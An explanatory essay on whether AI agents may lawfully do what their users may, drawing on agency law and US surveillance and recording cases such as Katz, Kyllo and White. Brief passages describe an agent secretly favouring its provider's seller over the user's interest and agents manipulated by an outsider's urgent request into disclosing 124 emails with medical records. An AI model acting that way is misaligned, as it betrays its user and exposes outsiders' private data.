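# Should AI agents inherit the legal permissions of the humans they act for?

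## What would it mean for an AI agent to inherit a person's permissions?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's instruction, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a camera. The user states a goal and the agent works out the steps. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats January 2025 as a turning point because OpenAI then released Operator, an agent that could order groceries and reserve restaurant tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person does.

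Much of what people ask AI agents to do is looking, listening, reading and logging in, which people are mostly free to do themselves. A permission here means the legal freedom to do something without wronging anyone. It can come from the general law, someone's consent or a contract. Inheritance is the view that an AI agent may lawfully do on a person's behalf whatever that person may lawfully do. The law firm Baker McKenzie found in mid-2026 that few American statutes or decisions mention AI agents, so lawyers have to work from older rules about agency, privacy and access to computers.

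A user might give an AI agent four tasks: watching the street through a camera on a front windowsill, listening and taking notes at a meeting to which a colleague invited the user, logging in to an online shop with the user's password to buy boots, and reading public records about a neighbour, such as deeds, court filings and building permits. Most people could do any of these in person without breaking a law, though for different reasons. Nothing forbids looking at a street. Attending the meeting depends on the invitation, using the account depends on the shop's terms, and reading the records depends on rules that open them to everyone.

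### The user, the provider and the outsider

The principal is the person an agent acts for, which in all four assignments is the user. The provider is the company that makes or runs the agent. The outsider is whoever the agent observes, or whoever owns the system it uses: the people on the pavement, the others at the meeting, the shop, the neighbour. Limits on permission exist mostly to protect the outsider.

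The relationship between a person and a human agent involves only the two of them, but several companies can stand between a person and an AI agent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes how one company trains the model, another may host it, and a third builds it into an application with its own standing instructions. The user's request is added on top of these layers, most of which the user can't see or change.

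The provider's interests can therefore affect how the agent carries out an errand. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent that has to find an item for less than $500. It finds one at $425 but picks another at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The provider may also keep what the agent sees. A resident's freedom to look at the street does not obviously allow a software company to store a month of pictures of it, so anyone who argues that agents should inherit a person's permissions has to say whether their providers inherit them too.

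Outsiders can also steer an agent. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails, whose contents included Social Security numbers and medical records, after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. On any view of inheritance, the owner's permission did not cover that disclosure. Some agents also work for the other side from the start. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the same argument, points out that a traveller who tells an airline's own booking agent to find a cheap seat is at best the third party.

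### A freedom, a claim and a power

The word "permission", like "right", covers several legal positions that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still widely accept his scheme but disagree about its details.

A freedom to act, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty not to act. A claim is a right in the strict sense, because it puts a duty on somebody else. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and nobody wrongs him if one of the owners grips the dish so tightly that he gets nothing. Much everyday observation is a privilege of this kind. A resident may look at the street, but a neighbour may park a van in front of the window. Similarly,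 a shop that welcomes visitors to its website may still block one of them, unless a contract or a statute forbids it.

Freedoms also hold against particular people. Suppose the owner of a salad promises one person never to eat it. The owner loses the freedom to eat it against that person but keeps it against everyone else. Likewise, someone who attends a meeting after promising the host not to record it loses the freedom to record against the host alone.

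A power is the ability to change legal relations, for instance by selling a thing, making a contract or appointing an agent. Hohfeld distinguished it from both physical ability and freedom. A landowner who has promised not to sell to a certain buyer still has the power to sell to that buyer, but breaches a duty by using it. When a user gives an AI agent the password to a shopping account, the agent becomes physically able to enter the account. A working password doesn't establish that the user has the legal power to authorize that entry, or that the user was free to share the password without breaching a duty to the shop.

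### Acting through another person

Agency law governs people who act through others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is its standard American statement. Courts treat it as authoritative, although it is not a statute. Under its definition, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

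Section 2304 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets a person authorize an agent to do "any acts which his principal might do", except those that require the principal's personal attention. The Montana Legislature's *What acts agent may perform* has the same rule, which dates to 1895 in that state. This broad rule works between human beings because of the limits around it, so it is not by itself a full case for letting AI agents inherit a person's permissions.

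To begin with, nobody can get through an agent what they could not do alone. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, written while its author was serving as the Restatement's reporter, or lead drafter, gives the case of a minor who has an adult sign a contract. The contract may not bind the minor, since courts look through the agent to the principal's own capacity. (Human agents can of course have permissions of their own. A lawyer may argue in court for a client who has no licence to practise, but that permission comes from the lawyer's licence and owes nothing to the client.)

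An agent's authority also covers only what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. OpenCasebook, an online textbook, gives the example of a car owner who asks for a brake repair. The owner doesn't have to expressly authorize the use of a half-inch socket, but hasn't authorized a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Most instructions raise questions that fall somewhere between these extremes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant who hears at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of further direction, the choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person in the assistant's position could believe the employer wanted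 it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent buying boots may look up the user's size in past orders, but opening a store credit account to get ten per cent off would be hard to defend.

People must do some things themselves. A citizen cannot send a friend to the polling station to choose a candidate, a witness cannot take the oath through a representative, and a student cannot have someone else sit an exam. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, if an agent performs such an act, it does not count as the principal's. Shareholders routinely vote by proxy, which the Restatement also covers, so an act's outward form does not determine whether a person must do it themselves. Invitations can be personal too. If the host of a meeting wanted one particular colleague, even a human stand-in has no right to attend.

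These rules developed mainly around powers. Hohfeld's list of what an agent receives includes the powers to convey the principal's property, bind the principal to a contract and discharge a debt. By contrast, a friend who agrees to watch the street from a resident's window borrows only a place to stand, because the friend was already free to look, just as a friend who reads court files was already free to read them. Because human agents already had these freedoms, the question of inheriting them seldom arose, and the old agency cases offer little guidance for software, which has no freedoms of its own.

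### Software as an instrument

The prevailing view is that software cannot be a legal agent, because an agent must be a person, able to hold rights and owe duties. DeMott classes the "electronic agent" with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Restatement's commentary takes the same position, though only "at present", and Kolt notes that it cites a single article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Kolt considers AI agents actors and no longer mere tools, but he uses agency law to analyse the problems they cause and leaves open whether it applies to them. Desai and Riedl hold that AI agents are fundamentally software, and treat agency law as a specification of harms that engineers should prevent.

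In DeMott's view, users get no special excuse when a program misbehaves. An employer can escape liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of their own, but a misbehaving program is not on a frolic. Agency law treats its user like the user of any other faulty machine, even if nobody foresaw the fault. Legislators have moved in the same direction. Baker McKenzie explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. California now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Any duty of loyalty to the user would fall on the provider, not the software.

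The instrument view also changes what inheritance can mean, because a person's permissions don't pass to a tool. The resident with the camera is still the one watching the street, so the question is whether the resident's freedom to look includes looking through a camera. Often the means make no difference, and nobody needs separate permission to read a deed with glasses on. But a right to cross a field on foot doesn't include a right to drive a lorry across it. The fact that users must answer for what their agents do therefore doesn't show that they were free to do it through an agent.

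### The strong and the weak claim

Under the strong form of the inheritance claim, an AI agent may do anything for its user that the user may do, whatever method it uses. Under the weak form, the agent may never do more than the user may, and it might be allowed less when it works in a way the user could not.

The strong form has the advantage of simplicity. Users can know in advance what their agents may do, and an outsider who tolerates human readers but objects to automated ones has to explain what the extra injury is. The old maxim that he who acts through another acts himself also supports the strong form, although Hohfeld complained that such metaphors hide the real nature of agency, which includes a grant of particular powers. The limits on delegation fit the weak form better, because even a trusted human agent doesn't receive every permission the principal has. The disagreement has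 already reached the courts in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over a shopping agent, and one proposal for settling it is a legal presumption that agents inherit their users' authorization.

The weak form depends on what may shrink the permission, and there are four candidates. The first is sharper perception, since the camera on the sill may read a number plate, or a letter in someone's hand, that the resident could not make out. The second is complete memory, which matters most at the meeting, where the other speakers expect a listener to forget most of what they say. The third is aggregation, which means combining separate pieces of information to reveal more than they did separately. A deed, a lawsuit and a building permit may each reveal little, but together show that the neighbour is divorcing, short of money and away until spring. The fourth is the volume of acts. A person checks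 the price of boots a few times in an evening, while an agent can check it thousands of times an hour, and Kolt doubts that ordinary methods of monitoring can keep up with agents at such speed and scale.

Binoculars, tape recorders, private detectives and mail-order firms each supplied one of these long ago, but an AI agent can supply all four together, without a person having to listen to the recordings.

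### The Fourth Amendment and private observers

American judges have considered technology and observation mostly in cases against the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a search generally requires a warrant, so whether the police need one often depends on what counts as a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents without a warrant had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded Charles Katz's half of several calls about bets. Earlier decisions looked for a physical intrusion, and the agents never entered the booth, so under those decisions the government would have won. The Supreme Court held that the FBI had still carried out a search, because a man who shuts the door of a telephone booth may assume that he is not broadcasting his words to the world.

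Later courts took their test for a search from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion in *Katz*. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. An intrusion on property remains a separate way to show a search. The majority added that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, even in their own homes. That limit is relevant to both the window and the public records.

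The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. A private eavesdropper who attached the same device to the same booth would not have violated it, though he might well have broken another law, such as a statute on recording conversations. The main exception is a private person who acts as an instrument of the police. An agent carrying out any of the four assignments for a private user therefore cannot violate the amendment, however good the camera on the sill. If a detective sends the agent to the same window, the amendment applies. The police cases don't govern private users, but they are still useful because judges had to explain why a device, or a long record, makes observation worse than a passer-by's glance, and few other parts of American law contain so much reasoning on this point.

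## When does using a device make looking unlawful?

The police may look without a warrant at whatever a member of the public could see from the same place. American judges have found it harder to rule on equipment. In cases from 1927 to 2013, they had to decide whether using a searchlight, a plane, a mapping camera, a helicopter, a heat sensor or a trained dog turned looking into a search. "Unlawful" in these cases means unlawful without a warrant.

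Courts have had the least difficulty with artificial light. In *United States v. Lee* (1927), a Prohibition-era case, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that a Coast Guard boatswain followed a motorboat out of Gloucester harbor, lost it after sundown, found it again 24 miles from land and shone a searchlight on it. There was alcohol on board. The Court compared the searchlight to a marine glass or field glass and held that the Constitution prohibited neither. In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), an officer had shone a flashlight into a car. Police Magazine quotes a passage from the decision calling it "beyond dispute" that this infringed no Fourth Amendment right. One way to understand these decisions is that a light shows only what anyone standing there in daylight would have seen.

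### Looking from the air

Looking from an unusual place was harder to judge. In September 1982, police in Santa Clara, California, received an anonymous tip that marijuana was growing in a backyard. A six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner one blocked the view from the ground, so two officers flew over the house in a private plane at 1,000 feet and recognized the plants with the naked eye. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search. The yard was part of the curtilage, the ground immediately around a home, where people have a strong claim to privacy. But Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that anyone flying over could have seen the same plants, and that because air travel was routine, the owner could not reasonably expect them to go unseen from the air.

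The lower court had thought it important that the officers flew there specifically to inspect this yard. Burger could not see why the owner's expectation of privacy would depend on a plane's purpose if its height was the same. He also thought the officers' training in recognizing marijuana was irrelevant, which matters for AI models because they might be thought of as extremely well-trained observers. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that the whole decision rested on the airspace being open to everyone, and that the majority had not explained why this should deprive people of privacy in an enclosed yard.

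The officers had also taken a photograph, but it did not show the true colour of the plants and played no part in the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the use of a camera in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), which it decided the same day. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to inspect the power plants at Dow's 2,000-acre site in Midland, Michigan, a second time. When the company refused, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who took pictures from 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet with a mapping camera fixed to the floor of a plane. Enlargements of the lowest shots showed power lines half an inch thick. The same five justices again found no search.

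Burger accepted that the camera gave the agency more detail than the naked eye would have, but held that enhancing human vision "somewhat" raised no constitutional problem. He gave weight to the industrial setting and to the fact that the pictures showed no identifiable faces, secret documents or objects as small as a class ring. The power lines were visible only because they stood out against snow. He suggested that using satellites, or other sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public", might require a warrant. He considered a device that could hear conversations through walls far more serious.

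Powell also dissented in *Dow Chemical*. He pointed out that the camera had cost more than $22,000 and that members of the public were unlikely to buy one. He warned that if the availability of equipment became the test, people would lose privacy as advanced technology spread.

The third aerial case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Riley* (1989), had no majority opinion. Michael Riley kept a greenhouse behind his mobile home in rural Florida. Trees, shrubs and the home hid its contents from the ground, but two roof panels were missing. An officer circled twice in a helicopter at 400 feet and saw marijuana through the gaps. Five justices voted for the police. Justice Byron White, writing for four of them, relied on the fact that any member of the public could legally have flown a helicopter at that height. He noted that the United States had more than 10,000 registered helicopters and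 found no sign that such flights were rare.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the Supreme Court's fifth vote on a narrower ground. She asked how regularly the public actually flies at 400 feet, and Riley had offered no evidence of that. Justice William Brennan's dissent, which two colleagues joined, used much the same test but reached the opposite answer because few ordinary citizens have access to a helicopter. Justice Harry Blackmun, the fourth dissenter, wrote separately.

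White's approach and O'Connor's could give different results for software. Suppose anybody may legally run a program that identifies each car passing a window, but hardly anybody does. On White's reasoning the police would be free to run it too, whereas on O'Connor's the rarity of its use would count in favour of the drivers.

### The heat of a house

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that scanning Danny Kyllo's home with a thermal imager was a search. The device detects infrared radiation and displays warmth in shades of grey. In January 1992, two men used one from a vehicle across the street from the house, in Florence, Oregon. The scan showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the house and the neighbouring homes. A federal agent concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps, and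 a warrant based partly on the scan led to the discovery of more than 100 plants.

Under Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, the police conduct a search if they use sense-enhancing technology to obtain information about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have obtained without physically intruding on a protected area, at least where the technology is "not in general public use". Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent divided this test into four elements.

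"Sense-enhancing technology" evidently includes crude equipment. The trial court in *Kyllo* had found that the imager emitted no rays, could not see through walls or windows, and showed no people. Stevens thought the category was much too wide and feared it would include a mechanical substitute for a drug-sniffing dog, or a sensor that detected only the odour of deadly bacteria.

The information must also concern the interior of a home, but it can be trivial. Scalia refused to make judges decide which household details are intimate, because an officer could not know before a scan what it would show. A simple imager might reveal when the lady of the house takes her bath, while a much better one might reveal only that someone had left a closet light on. *Kyllo* did not replace the older test of reasonable expectations for cars, telephone booths and even yards, where Scalia acknowledged that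 the test may be difficult to refine.

Stevens and Scalia disagreed more sharply over the requirement that, without the device, the police could have learned the fact only by intruding. Stevens pointed out that a passer-by might notice which part of a house was warm from the way snow melted on the roof. Scalia answered that nobody outside could have detected the relative heat of Kyllo's home that night without the imager. He added that the police may not use unlawful means to learn something just because they could have learned it lawfully. They might find out how many people live in a house by watching it all year, he wrote, but that would not make it lawful to break in and count them.

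### A dog on the porch

The observers in *Kyllo* stayed on the street, but in 2006 a Miami detective walked a drug-sniffing dog up the path to Joelis Jardines's front door. The dog sniffed along the base of the door and sat down, its trained signal, and the police used the alert to get a warrant. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held, again by five votes to four, that using the dog to sniff at the door was a search.

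Earlier decisions had allowed dogs to sniff luggage at an airport and a car at a traffic stop, so the use of a dog did not by itself decide the case. Scalia's majority opinion relied on property rights. A door knocker implies permission for strangers to come up the front path, knock, wait briefly and leave. That permission is limited to a particular purpose as well as a particular place, so it doesn't cover exploring the porch for evidence, with or without a dog. By the same reasoning, a visitor may not stand on the path and look into the house through binoculars.

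The officers' purpose was therefore irrelevant in the plane over the backyard in *Ciraolo* but decisive on the porch. The officers in the plane needed nobody's consent to be there, whereas anyone on a porch relies on the householder's. An AI agent that watches a public street differs in the same way from one that enters somebody else's property or computer system. Scalia added that once the police have physically intruded, how old or familiar their tools are does not matter.

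Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), thought the majority had invented a rule of trespass. The detective had used the normal path and stayed for a minute or two. People who deliver leaflets also come to the door without speaking to anyone, and they aren't considered trespassers. Another detective had smelled the marijuana himself from the porch.

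Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority. She and two colleagues added that the case was just as easy under *Kyllo*, because the police had used Franky, a device not in general public use, to learn what was inside a home. Alito noted that people have kept dogs for about 12,000 years and that law enforcement has used their sense of smell for centuries. Kagan replied that dogs trained to detect drugs go back only a few decades, and that such a dog differs from a neighbour's poodle as much as strong binoculars differ from ordinary glass.

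### When everyone has the device

Alito and Kagan counted different things, and the outcome of a "general public use" test can depend on which description a court accepts. The *Kyllo* majority also did not explain how much use is enough. Stevens cited evidence in the record that the manufacturer had made nearly a thousand units of the imager in question and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and that there were 5,000 to 6,000 units of a similar product. He also noted that half a dozen national companies would rent an imager to anyone who telephoned.

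Those figures total between 10,000 and 12,000 devices, roughly the number of registered helicopters that White cited in *Riley*. Helicopters were common enough to defeat Riley's claim, but Scalia was quite confident that thermal imaging was not routine. The comparison is crude, since helicopters each pass over many homes and people are used to seeing them, but it suggests that sales figures alone can't answer the question.

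The larger problem is that this element makes one person's protection depend on what other people buy. If imagers became as common as binoculars, a homeowner in Kyllo's position might lose the rule's protection without changing anything about the house. Stevens called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to obtain. Consumers can now buy thermal cameras that plug into a phone.

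Scalia did not really defend the element in *Kyllo*. He traced it to *Ciraolo*, where routine air travel had made the expectation of privacy unreasonable, and declined to reexamine it. His stated aim was to preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, an approach scholars call equilibrium-adjustment. The element fits badly with that aim because it lets the protection lapse once a device becomes popular.

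The element still has some merit, because people who know what their neighbours' equipment can do are able to take precautions, and the law can reasonably expect them to take some. O'Connor made this point in *Riley* about fences beside public roads, but she also observed that nobody can block every view of a yard from the air without giving up the enjoyment of it. Precautions against an AI model may be even harder, because a model can draw conclusions from things people have to reveal in daily life, such as when they leave for work and what they carry.

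AI agents could become common much faster than helicopters or thermal imagers did. The police first used a helicopter in 1947, and by 1980 they had about 1,500. An agent can run through a phone that its user already owns. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of Americans who own a smartphone rose from 56 per cent in 2013 to 91 per cent in 2025. More than a billion people may soon carry an agent, and a provider can give all of them a new ability in one software update. That ability might then be in general public use within a few days.

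Much would then depend on how courts describe the technology. If they ask whether AI agents are in general public use, the answer will soon be yes, and this element will protect nobody from them. Courts could instead ask about a particular ability, such as reading lips from across a street. That ability may still not be in general public use even though the program is on every phone, because few people use it that way. Kagan's treatment of the dog supports the narrower description.

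The words "at least" in Scalia's test also leave open whether using a common device to learn about the inside of a home is a search. The Supreme Court held only that using a rare one is. A later majority could drop the rarity requirement and keep the rest of the rule, which would protect the interior of a home however many people owned the device.

### Sensing and inferring

The imager sensed heat that people cannot see, whereas AI agents often infer more than a person would from an ordinary photograph, recording or document. The dispute in *Kyllo* about inference is therefore more relevant to AI agents than the dispute about heat.

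In his dissent, Stevens distinguished "through-the-wall" surveillance, which gives direct access to a private area, from "off-the-wall" surveillance, which only picks up what has already left it. He compared heat escaping from a house to the smell of cooking, which enters the public domain when it drifts outside. The imager recorded only that some outside surfaces were warmer than others. The officers inferred that someone was growing marijuana inside, and Stevens thought it absurd to call this inference a search. People draw similar conclusions from discarded garbage, lists of dialled telephone numbers and utility bills, none of which had counted as private in earlier cases.

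Scalia replied that *Katz* would have been decided the other way under this distinction, because the listening device picked up only sound waves that reached the outside of the telephone booth. A powerful microphone aimed at a house likewise collects only sound that has left it, and a satellite collects only light. He added that surveillance is not harmless just because it requires inference, since somebody has to interpret the signal even from radar that works through walls. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the police had inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Supreme Court still found a search.

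Stevens answered that the illegal act in *Karo* was monitoring the beeper, whatever the police concluded afterwards. He said he had never claimed that inference makes a search lawful, only that an inference cannot itself be a search. Scalia wrote in a footnote that if this was all the dissent meant, "we certainly agree."

Given the footnote, the justices disagreed about less than their rhetoric suggests. All nine accepted that merely thinking about lawfully obtained information is not a search. They disagreed about whether measuring the heat was a search, since the measurement meant little until someone interpreted it. The majority held that it was, because the device gathered something that unaided senses could not, and it counted what the police could learn from the reading against them.

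An agent that analyses an ordinary photograph takes no new measurements. Under both the majority's and the dissent's reasoning, the analysis alone would therefore probably not be a search, even if the police did it and it revealed something about the inside of a home. Burger's remark in *Ciraolo* that the officers' training was irrelevant supports this, since an expert who notices more than a novice is still looking at the same plants.

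The opposing argument is that a model can itself be a sense-enhancing device. Suppose a program could recover speech from the tiny vibrations of a windowpane in an ordinary video. The camera would record only light from the outside of the house, and the program would compute the rest. It would be odd if the police needed a warrant to attach a microphone to the window but not to run this program, and Scalia's answer about *Katz* applies to the program almost word for word. The better view here is that the camera and the program together make up the listening device.

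That suggests looking at what the program contributes. It acts as a sensor if it recovers a signal that no person could perceive in the footage, such as the speech or the text of a badly blurred letter, and as an expert if it draws a conclusion from things a person can plainly see. The two will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because a model may rely on patterns in an image that people would overlook even if someone pointed to them. *Kyllo* offers no method for deciding such cases.

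### Finding where a photograph was taken

AI models can often work out where someone took a photograph even if the file contains no location data. They use visible details such as road markings, sign lettering, roof shapes and hedge plants. Suppose a woman posts a picture of her new kitchen, with a strip of street visible through the window, and a stranger asks an AI agent for the address.

Under *Kyllo* this would probably not be a search even if the stranger were a detective. The woman took the picture herself, and the agent used no sensor to collect more information. Her address is not really information about the interior of her home, although it does let the detective identify whose kitchen is in the picture. A patient person who knew the area could have worked out the address from the same clues, and anybody with a suitable AI model can now try.

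*Katz* withdrew protection from what people *knowingly* expose. The woman knew she was showing people her kitchen, but she may have had no idea that a few feet of kerb and hedge would identify the street. *Kyllo* helps her a little, because the court of appeals had held it against Kyllo that he didn't try to conceal the heat leaving his house, and the Supreme Court reversed without requiring him to have tried. But the Court protected Kyllo against a measurement. To protect the woman, a court would have to hold that a conclusion drawn from her own published picture can be a search, and all nine justices in *Kyllo* seem to have rejected that idea.

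Greater accuracy would not change this. Stevens wrote that an officer's reasoning is not a search, whether the officer correctly infers that a man is growing marijuana or mistakenly infers that a woman is taking a bath. But accuracy matters a great deal to the people concerned, because a stalker may use a correct answer to find the woman's home or follow a wrong one to somebody else's.

Photographs also reveal more as models improve, and the cases conflict on how to treat that. In *Dow Chemical*, Burger judged the pictures by what they showed and refused to count potential invasions of privacy. In *Kyllo*, Scalia wrote that the rule had to take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. Scalia's approach suits stored photographs better, because anyone who keeps a picture can run a new model on it years later, when the person who posted it can no longer take it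 back.

### The resident at the window

In all these cases, a resident who watches the street from a front window has the strongest legal position, as does a police officer the resident has invited in. As Burger noted, the Fourth Amendment has never required officers to shield their eyes when they pass a home on a public road, and people on the pavement have put themselves in view of anyone who looks.

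An ordinary camera on the sill changes little as long as it points at the street. Cameras are very common, and in *Dow Chemical* using a far better one did not make looking a search. The looking is more likely to be unlawful if the camera can see into the house opposite. A detective who used a powerful zoom lens to read a letter on a neighbour's desk would be using technology to learn about the inside of a home, and might have had no other way to read it without going in. The remaining question would be whether such lenses are in general public use. A thermal camera would bring the case much closer to *Kyllo*, though perhaps less clearly so each year as more people own one.

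A model could also analyse the footage. It might detect that the neighbour's car has gone, that parcels are piling up and that the same upstairs light comes on at exactly seven every evening, and infer that the house is empty and the light is on a timer. Although this is information about the inside of a home, every clue was visible from the window, and an attentive resident could have reached the same conclusion. Under *Kyllo*, even a detective could therefore probably use the model to get this information without a warrant. The private resident has more freedom because the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind them, though in California a statute on enhanced devices applies.

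The resident could not easily have kept watching. In Scalia's example, counting the people in a house meant observing it all year, which would have taken so much work that it hardly threatened anyone. With a camera and an AI agent it takes little effort, and duration is not part of the *Kyllo* test. The Supreme Court has dealt with lengthy records of people's movements mainly in cases about phones, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie*.

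## Does perfect memory change what a listener may do?

Someone invited to a meeting may listen, take notes and tell other people about it afterwards, unless they owe the others confidentiality. The simplest argument for letting an AI agent record the meeting is that speakers already take the risk that a listener will remember and repeat their words, and a perfect memory only makes the repetition more accurate. The Supreme Court developed this argument in cases about informers and undercover agents, but courts and legislatures have been much less willing to apply it to private people.

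### Informers with recorders

In *On Lee v. United States* (1952), On Lee talked about his opium business with an old acquaintance who had come into his laundry in Hoboken, New Jersey. The acquaintance was an informer with a microphone in his coat, and a federal agent listened outside on a radio receiver. The Supreme Court upheld On Lee's conviction by five votes to four, partly because the informer had not trespassed, a point that stopped mattering after *Katz*. The other reason was that On Lee "was talking confidentially and indiscreetly with one he trusted", and that person had helped the agent overhear him.

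In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lopez v. United States* (1963), the listener made the recording himself. German Lopez, who ran an inn on Cape Cod, gave a tax agent named Roger Davis $420 to drop an inquiry into unpaid cabaret tax. Davis reported the bribe and returned three days later with a wire recorder in his pocket. Justice Harlan held for the majority that the jury could hear the recording. Davis was free to testify from memory, so Lopez was in effect claiming a right to rely on the flaws in that memory. LexPlug's *Lopez v. United States* summarizes the Court's reasoning that a man who offers a bribe risks having it accurately reproduced in court, whether from faultless memory or by a machine. The recorder also picked up only what Davis could hear himself.

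In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. White* (1971), an informer named Harvey Jackson carried a hidden transmitter through eight conversations with James White about narcotics, in homes, cars and a restaurant. The prosecution could not find Jackson for the trial, so the agents who had listened in testified instead. Justice Byron White, writing for four justices, saw no constitutional difference between an agent who writes down a conversation afterwards and one who records or transmits it. He thought a criminal who suspected a companion of informing would stop talking, whether or not the companion wore a wire. He added that a recording is more reliable than memory, and that an informer who has made one is less likely to change his story.

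This opinion never had a majority. Justice Hugo Black supplied the fifth vote because, according to Time's *Third-Party Snooping*, he believed the Fourth Amendment did not apply to eavesdropping. Justice Brennan thought *On Lee* was no longer good law and agreed with the result only because the events predated *Katz*, which did not apply retroactively. The police have nevertheless relied on the rule ever since.

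Justice White's reasoning is harder to extend to an ordinary office. He was discussing people who were planning crimes, and he assumed that they rarely suspected a wire. If they did, he wrote, "conversation would cease". AI note-takers are common enough that employees may well suspect one. In his point about reliability, he was also assuming an accurate record, but an AI agent's summary can omit a qualification or attribute a remark to the wrong person. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) advises companies to check AI transcripts and summaries for accuracy and completeness.

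### Harlan's dissent

Harlan, who wrote *Lopez*, dissented in *White*. He argued that the law helps decide which risks people have to bear, so judges should ask whether a free society ought to impose a risk such as betrayal, rather than merely report that it exists. LexPlug's *United States v. White* describes his contrast between a confidant who may later "tattle" and a "surreptitious third ear" that listens at the time.

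Harlan's main argument was about how people talk. Much of what they say is offhand, and they count on a small audience that will overlook or forget most of it. They also know that a listener who repeats a remark will have no document to prove it. If they suspected someone was transcribing them, they would choose their words much more carefully. Widespread bugging might therefore smother the "frivolous, impetuous, sacrilegious, and defiant discourse" that Harlan credited with liberating daily life, in a passage quoted by the encyclopedia entry *White, United States v. 401 U.S. 745 (1971)*. The people who lost this freedom would mostly be innocent. He wanted the police to get a warrant before using wired informers, not to ban the practice.

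In work meetings, people float ideas they haven't thought through, complain about clients, argue positions to test them and change their minds. They can do so partly because their colleagues will remember the decision and forget the discussion that led to it. With a searchable transcript, a manager or an opposing lawyer can find the worst remark three years later. Nobody in the meeting has a "faultless memory", so the comparison in *Lopez* assumes that speakers had already accepted a risk they hardly ever faced.

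Harlan objected only to an outsider listening in, and still thought a participant could record a conversation to keep an accurate account of it. But his remarks about forgetting apply just as well to the recorder in Davis's pocket. Brennan, who had dissented in *Lopez*, considered the two situations "rationally indistinguishable" and would have required a warrant for both. Alaska's supreme court sided with Brennan under its own constitution in *State v. Glass* (1978). According to Syfert's *Lopez v. United States, 373 U.S. 427 (1963)*, the Alaska court quoted Brennan's warning about "chilling all private, free, and unconstrained communication".

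Many AI note-takers both keep a complete record for the user and send the conversation to a company that nobody in the meeting is talking to.

### The guest with a hidden camera

None of these cases binds a private listener. The best-known decision involving one is *Dietemann v. Time, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also decided in 1971. A. A. Dietemann, a disabled veteran, treated people at his home with clay, minerals and herbs. Two employees of *Life* magazine got in by pretending a friend had sent them. One told him she had a lump in her breast, and he blamed rancid butter she had eaten years before. Her colleague photographed the examination with a hidden camera, and a transmitter in her handbag relayed the conversation to a car outside.

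The court upheld an award of $1,000 for invasion of privacy. Judge Shirley Hufstedler accepted that a host takes the risk that a visitor is an impostor who will repeat everything, but not the risk that the visitor will send photographs and recordings to the public. A guest may therefore be free to listen, remember and repeat what was said without being free to record it.

*Dietemann* is good authority against inheritance in a private home, but it is weaker elsewhere. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), the Seventh Circuit rejected a privacy claim against a television programme that had sent fake patients with hidden cameras into eye clinics, partly because the clinics were open to anyone who wanted their services. A staff meeting falls somewhere in between, since it is closed to the public but is not a private home.

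### Consent and notice

Legislatures have answered the question more directly than judges, but their rules differ. The federal Wiretap Act lets a private person record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. This does not apply to anyone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists Texas, New York and Washington, DC among the places that also require only one participant's consent, and notes that federal law does not displace stricter state standards.

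California is stricter and, under section 632 of its penal code, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording, even if a participant makes the recording. A conversation is generally not confidential if the participants should reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record it. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains that people can sue for at least $5,000 per violation under the state's privacy act without proving actual loss.

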